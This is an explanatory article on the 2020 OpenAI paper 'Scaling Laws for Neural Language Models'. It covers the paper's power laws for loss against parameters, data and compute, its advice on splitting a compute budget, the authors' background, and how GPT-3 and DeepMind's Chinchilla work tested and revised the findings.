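# "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models": the 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues, its findings and its reception

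## Who wrote the 2020 paper and what they wanted to know

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, published the research paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* on January 23, 2020. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that the models' prediction error shrank along smooth, simple curves as the models, the data and the computing power grew. A laboratory can use such a curve to estimate, from small, cheap models, how well a large, expensive one would do before paying to train it. AI companies have since planned their largest training runs this way. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised the paper's advice on how to use a given amount of computing power.

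### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text used for the 2020 paper, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the paper's models. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a fairly high probability and "parliament" almost none.

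Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start at random values. For each batch of training text, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then shifts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the data. N excludes the embedding tables, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, because Kaplan and colleagues found cleaner trends without them.

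The score is the loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gave the right token a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is about 3 nats, and at 50% it is 0.7. Spreading the probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. A drop of only 0.1 nats means that the right token typically gets about 10% more probability than before.

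Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments to its parameters, so C is roughly 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. The paper's unit is the petaflop-day, 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about 0.7 petaflop-days, as does training one with ten billion parameters on one billion tokens, so C alone does not show which is the better use of compute.

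In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. For example, in an invented family of models, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.8. The model with one million parameters has a loss of 4 nats, and those with ten million, a hundred million and one billion have losses of 3.2, 2.56 and 2.05. On logarithmic axes these four points lie on a straight line, whose steepness, about 0.1, is the exponent. The last improvement is smaller than the first but takes 900 million extra parameters rather than nine million. Because the returns diminish in a regular way, someone who had measured only the first three models could have predicted the loss of the fourth.

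### OpenAI in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It was a Transformer, a type of neural network in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the input. It had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor, GPT. It could write coherent paragraphs and do a little translation and question answering, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for either task.

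OpenAI hypothesized that more compute and data would bring further gains, but it gave no figure for them. It had built GPT-2 in four sizes, starting at 117 million parameters. When it released the 345-million version in May 2019, it compared the sizes in words, saying that this version was better than the smallest but produced coherent text less easily than the largest. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it noted that larger language models had appeared since August.

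A bigger model was the obvious next step, but researchers were largely guessing how much bigger to make it and how much more text to train it on. Wrong guesses were becoming expensive. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Danny Hernandez, a researcher at OpenAI, had helped show that the compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. At that pace, a laboratory could not find the right model size by training several models at full scale.

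### Measurements from 2017 to 2019

Other researchers had already found power laws in neural networks. The largest such effort was at the Chinese company Baidu, where Hestness, Narang and colleagues used roughly 50 years of processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They cut each training set into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model that did best on each piece. In all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

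The exponent for models that predict words was 0.066, so under that law, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times the data. Changing the network's design moved the line up or down but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones, provided the small datasets were big enough to lie on the straight part of the line.

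They also measured how the best model size grows with the amount of data, and their result conflicts with the 2020 paper. For their two-layer word models, the best size grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69. Ten times the data therefore required about five times the parameters, and a model ten times larger would need about 28 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model ten times larger needs only five or six times the data to avoid a penalty. They noted the conflict in one sentence of their related-work section but did not explain it.

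The results may conflict partly because the two teams asked different questions. The Baidu team asked which model does best on a fixed amount of text. It trained its word models without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising its data, and without dropout an oversized model can easily do worse. The OpenAI team used dropout, stopped training when the loss on unseen text stopped falling, and asked how much text a given model needs before more would hardly help. The two exponents therefore need not match. Still, they implied opposite advice on whether to gather text or enlarge the model.

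Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put model size and data into a single formula. In the notation used here its core is

error ≈ a/D^α + b/N^β + c

where a, b, α, β and c are constants fitted separately to each dataset. If the data stays fixed while the model grows, the middle term shrinks towards nothing and the error settles at a level that the data determines. The reverse holds for a fixed model. The constant c is the error that no amount of either will remove. A further function around this core covers models so small, or so short of data, that they do no better than guessing.

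In a more demanding test, Rosenfeld and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate. They fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error at full scale. On a standard image collection and a set of Wikipedia articles, the relative error of the predictions averaged under 5%, and its spread was also under 5%. But their experiments were modest in scale, and their largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words. The OpenAI team used up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, and one of its central results was how to divide a fixed compute budget.

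The third precedent came from inside OpenAI and concerned batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to move the parameters. A very large one gives an accurate estimate at great cost, and doubling it again changes almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, written with the OpenAI team that built agents to play the video game Dota 2, looked for the point where the one regime passes into the other. They derived this formula for the progress of a single step with batch size B:

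progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradient estimates from single examples vary compared with the size of their average. If it is one million tokens, a batch of one million achieves half of the greatest possible progress per step, and a batch of four million achieves 80%, which is 1.6 times the progress for four times the compute. The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save little time and waste compute, should therefore be close to the noise scale. The authors said their derivation relied on "many unfounded assumptions", but it predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on tasks ranging from recognising handwritten digits to playing Dota.

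Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models at one fixed batch size, which wasted compute in some runs and was too small for others. The formulas from McCandlish and colleagues let them estimate how much compute each run would have needed at a better batch size.

### The ten authors

A note on the paper's first page lists each person's contribution. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and were joint first authors. Tom Henighan ran the experiments with LSTMs, an older network design that processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the Transformer code. Jeffrey Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford built the text datasets. Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". The team overlapped heavily with the GPT-2 team. Radford, Wu and Amodei had signed the GPT-2 announcement, in which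 OpenAI thanked Child for work on the model.

Kaplan was the outsider in the group, a physicist who had taught at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. He had written his doctoral thesis at Harvard on holography, a topic in the theory of quantum gravity. The paper lists him under both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI.

Four of the ten, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown, co-founded Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, in 2021. Amodei became its chief executive and Kaplan its chief science officer. Jack Clark and Chris Olah, whom the paper thanks for comments on drafts, were also among the founders, and Henighan joined the company too. The plan took shape not long after the paper. In a 2023 interview that the investment firm a16z published, the interviewer recalled that Amodei and "Tom, one of your cofounders" had called about three years earlier to say they thought they would start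 a company.

### How the project began

Most of what participants have said about the project's origin dates from 2024 and 2025, when the laws were already famous and several of the speakers ran a company built on them. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young company founders, Kaplan (2025) said that the work began with his asking "the dumbest possible question". Everyone in the 2010s said that big data was important, so he asked how big it should be and how much it helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. He said his physics training had taught him to make broad trends precise. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he would ask whether they were sure and whether it could be a power law instead. The difference matters because exponential convergence soon leaves almost nothing to gain, whereas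 under a power law the gains continue, ever more slowly, across many multiplications of scale.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024, Amodei traced his own conviction about scaling back to late 2014, when he joined Baidu to work on speech recognition. He recalled noticing that the systems improved whenever he and his colleagues added layers, data or training time. He said that they did not measure this precisely, but they did measure at least some of it. The 2017 Baidu team cites a 2016 paper, with Amodei as first author, in which a speech model of fixed size made fewer errors as its training data grew, and describes the gains as a power law. Amodei said that the results of the first GPT later persuaded him that text was the place to scale up. He dated this to 2017, a year before OpenAI published that model.

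Anthropic's founders described a different motive in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation that the company released. One said that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Another said that the group enlarged the models because it wanted to train them on human judgements of their answers, and the existing models were not capable enough for that.

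In the introduction, Kaplan and colleagues state the narrower aim of measuring how the loss depends on a model's design, its size, the compute and the data. They do not present safety or forecasting AI's future as the purpose. The founders' account could still be true, since researchers often leave such motives out of technical papers. The acknowledgements lend it some support, as they name Hernandez, who had measured the growth of compute; Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety; and Ajeya Cotra, who later produced a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

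Documents also show Kaplan involved with AI earlier than he later recalled. In June 2025 he said that he had worked on AI for only about six years and had at first not believed the friends who called it important. But the batch-size paper lists him with OpenAI in December 2018. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016) records a discussion with Holden Karnofsky, who ran that grant-making organisation, about how to draw physicists into AI research, particularly on the risks of advanced systems. The notes, which don't mention scaling, show that Kaplan expected physicists to be hard to persuade.

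Kaplan dates the experiments to 2019, and a footnote in the paper supports this. In it, he and his coauthors write that the work of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which came out in September 2019, appeared after they had completed their own. Taken literally, this means the team had its main results by the end of that month, almost four months before publication.

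## The January 2020 experiments and the laws fitted to them

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. They varied the network's shape, its size, the amount of text and the length of training, first separately and then in pairs, and fitted simple formulas to the losses.

### The training runs

The text came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that OpenAI had gathered by following links on the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI included a page only if its link had at least three "karma", Reddit's tally of readers' votes, as a rough sign that people found the page worthwhile. The collection held 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens. The team kept 660 million of those tokens out of training and measured the loss on them, so a model could not score well by memorising its training text.

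Most runs lasted 250,000 steps. At each step the model processed 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. A complete run therefore covered 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection. The runs used the same schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments to the parameters. The rate rose over the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

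Leaving the embedding tables out of N made a large difference for small models. One two-layer network, which represented each token as a vector of 128 numbers, had about 390,000 parameters by the team's count, but its embedding tables held another 6.6 million. When the team plotted loss against parameter count, networks of different depths fell on separate curves if the tables were included, but nearly all fell on a single curve if they were left out.

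### Depth and width

A Transformer is a stack of layers, and its width is the length of the vector that each layer passes on for every token. For the standard design,

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

so a designer can spend the same N on a few wide layers or on many narrow ones. Kaplan and colleagues held N roughly fixed and varied the proportions. The loss moved by only a few percent. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of the largest GPT-2 design, which had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with a single layer, or with extreme proportions, strayed far from the trend. The rest of the paper depends on this result, because a law that predicts loss from N alone would be of little use if two models with the same N could differ widely.

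Still, a 3% difference in loss is not negligible, since by the paper's own parameter law, lowering the loss that much through size alone takes about 50% more parameters. Later experiments also suggest that shape should be chosen with some care. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes at twelve fixed sizes up to 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model with 1.01 billion parameters consistently outscored a 9-layer model of the same size, though on benchmark tests rather than on loss. But Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, measured a loss 0.12 nats higher for a 64-layer model of around seven billion parameters than for a slightly larger one with 32 layers. The 2020 finding holds up best for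 loss and for models of moderate shape.

It also applies only within the Transformer family. The LSTMs that the team trained for comparison predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of equal size, but did worse on later tokens.

### Three power laws

Each of the three laws gives the loss when one quantity is the bottleneck and the others are plentiful:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
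- Data: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute, in petaflop-days: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

For a model with one billion parameters, the first bracket comes to 88,000, and 88,000 to the power 0.076 is about 2.4 nats. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much each increase is worth:

| Quantity increased | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
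|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.95 of before | 0.84 of before | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.94 of before | 0.80 of before | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, optimally used | 0.97 of before | 0.89 of before | about 1,000,000 times |

For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until they had nearly stopped improving. For the data law, it trained models of a single size, about 700 million parameters, on smaller and smaller portions of the text. For the compute law, it looked for the lowest loss any model reached with a given amount of compute.

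Before fitting that last law, the team used formulas from McCandlish and colleagues to adjust each run's compute to the amount it would have needed with small batches. The critical batch size roughly doubles for every 13% drop in loss, so the correction changed during each run. Without the correction, the exponent was 0.057.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) draws a pessimistic conclusion from the millionfold figure. It describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required rose as the 20th power of the result. The arithmetic is correct, but halving the loss is a harsh standard because part of the loss is unavoidable. If that part is 1.5 nats, a model that improves from 3 nats to 2.25 has eliminated half of its avoidable loss, and under the compute law this takes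 about 300 times the compute rather than a million times. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point with a thought experiment. Appending random tokens to every passage would raise every model's loss by a constant without making any model worse at language, so the loss above the unavoidable minimum would be the more meaningful measure.

The 2020 formulas have no constant term for irreducible error, so the loss they predict falls towards zero as N, D or C grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues had included such a term. The OpenAI team knew that the curves must flatten eventually, but it saw no sign of this in its data and could not estimate the loss at which it would happen.

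### Size and data together

In practice a model may be short of both parameters and text. For this case the team combined the first two laws:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

Here α_N is 0.076, α_D, refitted on the combined data, is 0.103, and N_c and D_c are constants. The formula reduces to a parameter law with unlimited text, because the second term vanishes, and to a data law with an unlimited model, because the first term vanishes. Kaplan and colleagues also wanted the penalty for limited text to shrink in proportion to 1/D once text is plentiful, as the noise in a finite sample does. They admitted that this requirement had much weaker support than the others and said that the best argument for the formula was how well it fit. The fit was excellent except for the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only 40 steps.

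The formula yields a rule about overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. The penalty depends on N^0.74 divided by D. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data to keep the penalty the same. Two runs that differed only in their random starting values typically ended about 0.02 nats apart, and to keep overfitting below that level a model needs roughly

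D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

To avoid overfitting, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 4 billion tokens of training data, and one with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion, roughly all of WebText2. The team's largest models did overfit slightly.

Later work has given some support to the shape of this formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues had added a term for size to a term for data, and DeepMind's 2022 study did the same. In such a sum, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Raising the sum to a power, as the 2020 formula does, makes the benefit of extra text depend on the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 training runs and found this dependence throughout. Increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The team added an outer exponent to DeepMind's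 formula, which typically cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For models much larger than those in the fit, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of runs but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another. Their version keeps a constant floor and separate exponents for size and data, so it supports the 2020 formula only in its coupling of the two.

### Dividing a compute budget

The overfitting rule gives the text a model needs to avoid a penalty. It does not settle how to spend a fixed amount of compute, because a laboratory can also stop training early and put what it saves into a bigger model. To find the best split, Kaplan and colleagues first described the loss during training, with plentiful text, as a function of model size and the number of steps S:

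L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

The first term is the converged loss, which the model would reach if training went on indefinitely. The second is the loss that more steps would remove. S_c is about 2,100, and S is the number of steps a run would need with very large batches.

Kaplan and colleagues then held compute fixed. Training a model with N parameters for S steps at batch size B takes C = 6 × N × B × S operations, so doubling the parameters halves the number of steps. That lowers the first term by about 5% and raises the second by about 69%, so the exchange is worth making only when the second term is much smaller than the first.

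The lowest loss lies where a small exchange makes no difference. Adding 1% to the parameters lowers the first term by 0.077% of its value, and giving up 1% of the steps raises the second by 0.76% of its value. The two effects cancel when

0.077 × first term = 0.76 × second term

The second term must therefore be about a tenth of the first. (The critical batch size depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small trade between model size and training steps leaves the loss unchanged, so the critical batch size doesn't affect this ratio.) Training should stop when the loss is about 10% above its converged value, whatever the compute budget. Researchers usually trained for much longer. Compared with stopping at 2% above convergence, stopping at 10% reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute.

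The same balance determines how the model should grow. Because the two terms stay in proportion, each must shrink as fast as the total loss. Dividing the loss by a factor k therefore means multiplying N by k^(1/0.077), or about k^13, the number of steps by k^(1/0.76), or about k^1.3, and the critical batch size by k^(1/0.21), or about k^4.8. Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it grows by about k^19, mostly through N.

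In the paper's main text this calculation gives a compute exponent of 0.054 and a model size that grows as C^0.71. The appendix puts the compute exponent at 0.052, which matches the sum above and would make the growth of N closer to C^0.68. The team also measured both directly, by finding which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and got 0.050 and

N ∝ C^0.73, D ∝ C^0.27

Ten times the compute should therefore go toward training a model about five times larger on about twice the data. Most of the extra data goes into larger batches, so the number of training steps rises by only about 7%.

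The recommended number of training tokens per parameter falls sharply over large increases in compute. With the paper's constants, the best use of one petaflop-day is to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, or 15 tokens per parameter. With a thousand petaflop-days, the best model would have some 200 billion parameters but train on only 130 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter.

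The close match between 0.71 and 0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from largely the same training runs and any fault in those runs would affect both. The exponent also depends heavily on the batch-size correction. Without it, the exponent was 0.88, as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes. That paper and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced much of the gap between the 2020 advice and DeepMind's to how parameters and compute were counted and to the learning-rate settings. The counting alone can have a large effect. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), experiments with two-layer models gave an exponent of 0.74 when embedding parameters were excluded, but when they were included, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate.

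Kaplan and colleagues estimated, however, that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A laboratory could therefore depart from the rule for one training run without much harm, but a wrong exponent would move its models further from the best size with every increase in compute.

### Where the laws collide

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold as compute kept growing. The overfitting rule requires the training text to grow as C^0.54, where C is training compute, but under the allocation rule it grows only as C^0.27, even if the model never sees the same passage twice.

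With the paper's constants, the allocation rule gives about 20 billion tokens at one petaflop-day. The data law puts the lowest loss achievable with that much text at 2.1 nats, and the compute law predicts 2.7, so the two are consistent. At 10,000 petaflop-days, the allocation rule gives only about 240 billion tokens, and both laws give a loss of roughly 1.7 nats. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for a model of any size, so at least one of the laws must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the laws cross near 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, and warned that each number could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

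They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the original paper, soon offered a less dramatic explanation after finding the same conflict in models of small images. Larger models learn more from each example, so the larger the model, the closer its loss during a first pass through the data comes to the limit set by the data law. Henighan and colleagues suggested that near the crossing, a single pass would extract almost everything from the data, and the compute curve would bend to follow the data law. A blog post about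 their paper, *the scaling inconsistency*, compares a bigger model to better mining equipment, which gets more out of a quarry but never more than the quarry holds. It adds that the 10% stopping rule must also break down, because a sufficiently efficient model gets closer than 10% to its converged loss before it finishes one pass, and further progress then depends on more data.

If this is right, the crossing depends largely on the allocation rule and is weak evidence about the entropy of language. DeepMind concluded in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. By the 2020 data law, the lowest possible loss would then fall with an exponent of about 0.048 as compute grows, close enough to the compute law's 0.050 to remove most of the conflict. Progress also continued past the crossing. Forethought puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25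 operations, or about 230,000 petaflop-days, which is 23 times the predicted crossing and beyond the paper's margin of error. Forethought describes the step up from GPT-3 as a perceptible leap. This counts against the idea that models would have nothing left to learn from text, though not decisively, since GPT-4 may not have followed the 2020 recipe.

### The authors' caveats

In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues list doubts about their own analysis. The first is that they had no solid theory for any of the laws, so they could not tell where the laws would stop being reliable. This gap has begun to close only recently. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model trained on real text. Their theory predicts the data exponent from two measurable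 properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding context gets longer. The prediction closely matched training runs on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. The theory does not cover the exponents for parameters and compute, which Kaplan and colleagues had called "especially mysterious".

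Kaplan and colleagues were also not confident in their predictions of the critical batch size at losses far from those they had measured. They had not thoroughly explored small datasets or tried different ways of preventing overfitting, and they thought better methods might change the results. Their estimate of compute left out the cost of relating tokens across a passage, which becomes important when passages are very long compared with the model's width.

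The design also had limits that a wider range would not have fixed. One laboratory trained every model on a single dataset, WebText2, made up of English-language text from web links. When the team tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, which suggests that the trends were not specific to the test set. However, the team did not repeat the training on other text. Outsiders cannot refit the curves because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the raw data is not public. The experiments also measured only loss, so they did not show how much more capable a lower loss makes a model.

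The last two caveats concern tuning. The authors had tuned the learning rate but might have missed some other setting that affects scaling. They also suspected that short runs could use a higher learning rate than long ones, but they had not tried higher rates on runs stopped before convergence, the kind of run they recommended.

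## Later experiments: GPT-3, other kinds of data and the Chinchilla revision

In May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It described GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times larger than any model in the scaling paper. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The team wrote that, on the basis of the scaling paper's analysis, it trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical".

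### GPT-3 and the compute trend

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and added six tiny models to the plot of loss against compute. Henighan and colleagues give the curve fitted to the best losses as

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop-days. The January compute law, written the same way, is 2.66 × C^−0.050. The two fits used different text and counted compute differently, so the match between the exponents means more than the match between the constants. At GPT-3's budget of about 3,640 petaflop-days, the new curve gives a loss of 1.73 nats. Brown and colleagues had extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from a power law. They stopped short of the 10,000 petaflop-days or so at which the January laws collide.

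The GPT-3 result supported the claim that loss falls predictably with compute. It was a much weaker test of how to divide compute between model size and data, because OpenAI trained every model on 300 billion tokens and didn't use the same compute to train smaller models on more tokens. If the largest models were all somewhat too big for their data, their losses would be slightly higher than necessary but could still lie close to a straight line.

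GPT-3 also provided the first evidence on whether a lower loss makes a model more capable, which the January experiments had left open. Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without seeing any examples, 8 points above the previous best. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

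### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues reported the same kind of experiment on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Here the curves flattened within the range of the experiments, so the team added a constant to the power law:

L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute. The team interpreted L∞, the irreducible loss, as the entropy of the data. The second term, the reducible loss, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This reading assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

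For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, each image is a sequence of 192 tokens, and the fitted law for loss with N parameters is 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24 nats per token. The constant, 3.12, is the loss that no model could remove, and it comes to about 600 nats per image. With a billion parameters, the second term is about 0.02, or 4 nats per image. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, a larger model could still reduce the loss of a billion-parameter model by up to about 360 nats per image. When the team retrained its image models to classify photographs, the larger ones kept doing better even after the original loss had almost levelled off. For language, the team could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the constant even with GPT-3's data.

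The best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, or about 0.7 overall. This is close to the January exponent of 0.73, but the agreement is weak evidence that the exponent was right. The language figure in the comparison was the January one, and the new experiments used some of the same methods, so they would share any bias those methods caused. Tomer Porian and colleagues pointed out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the new experiments left the same part of the compute uncounted and raised the learning rate just as slowly at the start of training.

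### DeepMind's revision

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on between 5 billion and more than 400 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. The team estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a by three methods:

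- It trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50.
- It fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes with each, and used a parabola to locate the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
- It fitted a formula to all the final losses, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which has the same core as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019. This gave 0.46.

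The third figure follows from the formula's exponents. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest when the effects of the two changes cancel, which happens when α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. To keep that balance as compute grows, N^α must grow in proportion to D^β, so a equals β/(α + β). If α and β are about the same, parameters and tokens should grow equally. Ten times the compute should then go to a model about three times larger, trained on about three times the text, whereas OpenAI had recommended a model five times larger and twice the text. The second method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

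DeepMind then tested the rule at full scale. Gopher, its largest language model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods implied that the best model for Gopher's compute had only 40 to 70 billion parameters. So the team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took less compute to run.

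The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and a different mix of text, and with four times as much data, its training set was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. But they had also compared models of the sizes given by the two laboratories' rules for 10^21 operations, about 12 petaflop-days, and the one sized by their own rule clearly did better there too.

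### GPT-3's budget under each rule

GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 operations, show how far apart the rules are. The allocation formulas of Kaplan and colleagues use compute adjusted to small batches, which is half of what a run at the critical batch size uses, so the figure to enter is 1,820 petaflop-days:

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × 1,820^0.73 ≈ 310 billion parameters

D = 2 × 10^10 × 1,820^0.27 ≈ 150 billion tokens

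At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120), or about 51 billion parameters.

| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula | 310 billion | 150 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI did not follow its own formula exactly for GPT-3. The model had a little over half the recommended number of parameters and was trained on twice the recommended amount of text. This brought it closer to the later Chinchilla rule, but it was still more than three times too large by that rule.

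### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues offered an explanation based on the learning-rate schedule. In one of OpenAI's 131-billion-token runs, the learning rate is still high after 10 billion tokens, so the loss at that point is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for 10 billion tokens. The 2020 data therefore overstated the loss that short runs could achieve. DeepMind showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that this changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

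In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song instead examined the effect of leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count. By the formula they fitted to DeepMind's models, the tables add about 100% to a network with 10 million other parameters but only 5% to one with a billion. Between the smaller network and the larger, the count without the tables grows by a factor of 100, but the total grows by a factor of only 52. Leaving out the tables therefore makes the best model's size seem to grow faster than it does.

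Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in OpenAI's size range, leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They also trained five very small models, with up to 4.6 million parameters. From these runs they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

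Porian and colleagues tested the explanations more directly, with over 900 training runs at roughly the scale of the 2020 experiments. They first imitated OpenAI's setup and reproduced its high exponent, then corrected one thing after another. On a large collection of web text the results were:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer counted | 0.71 |
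| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser tuned, learning rate constant after warmup | 0.50 |

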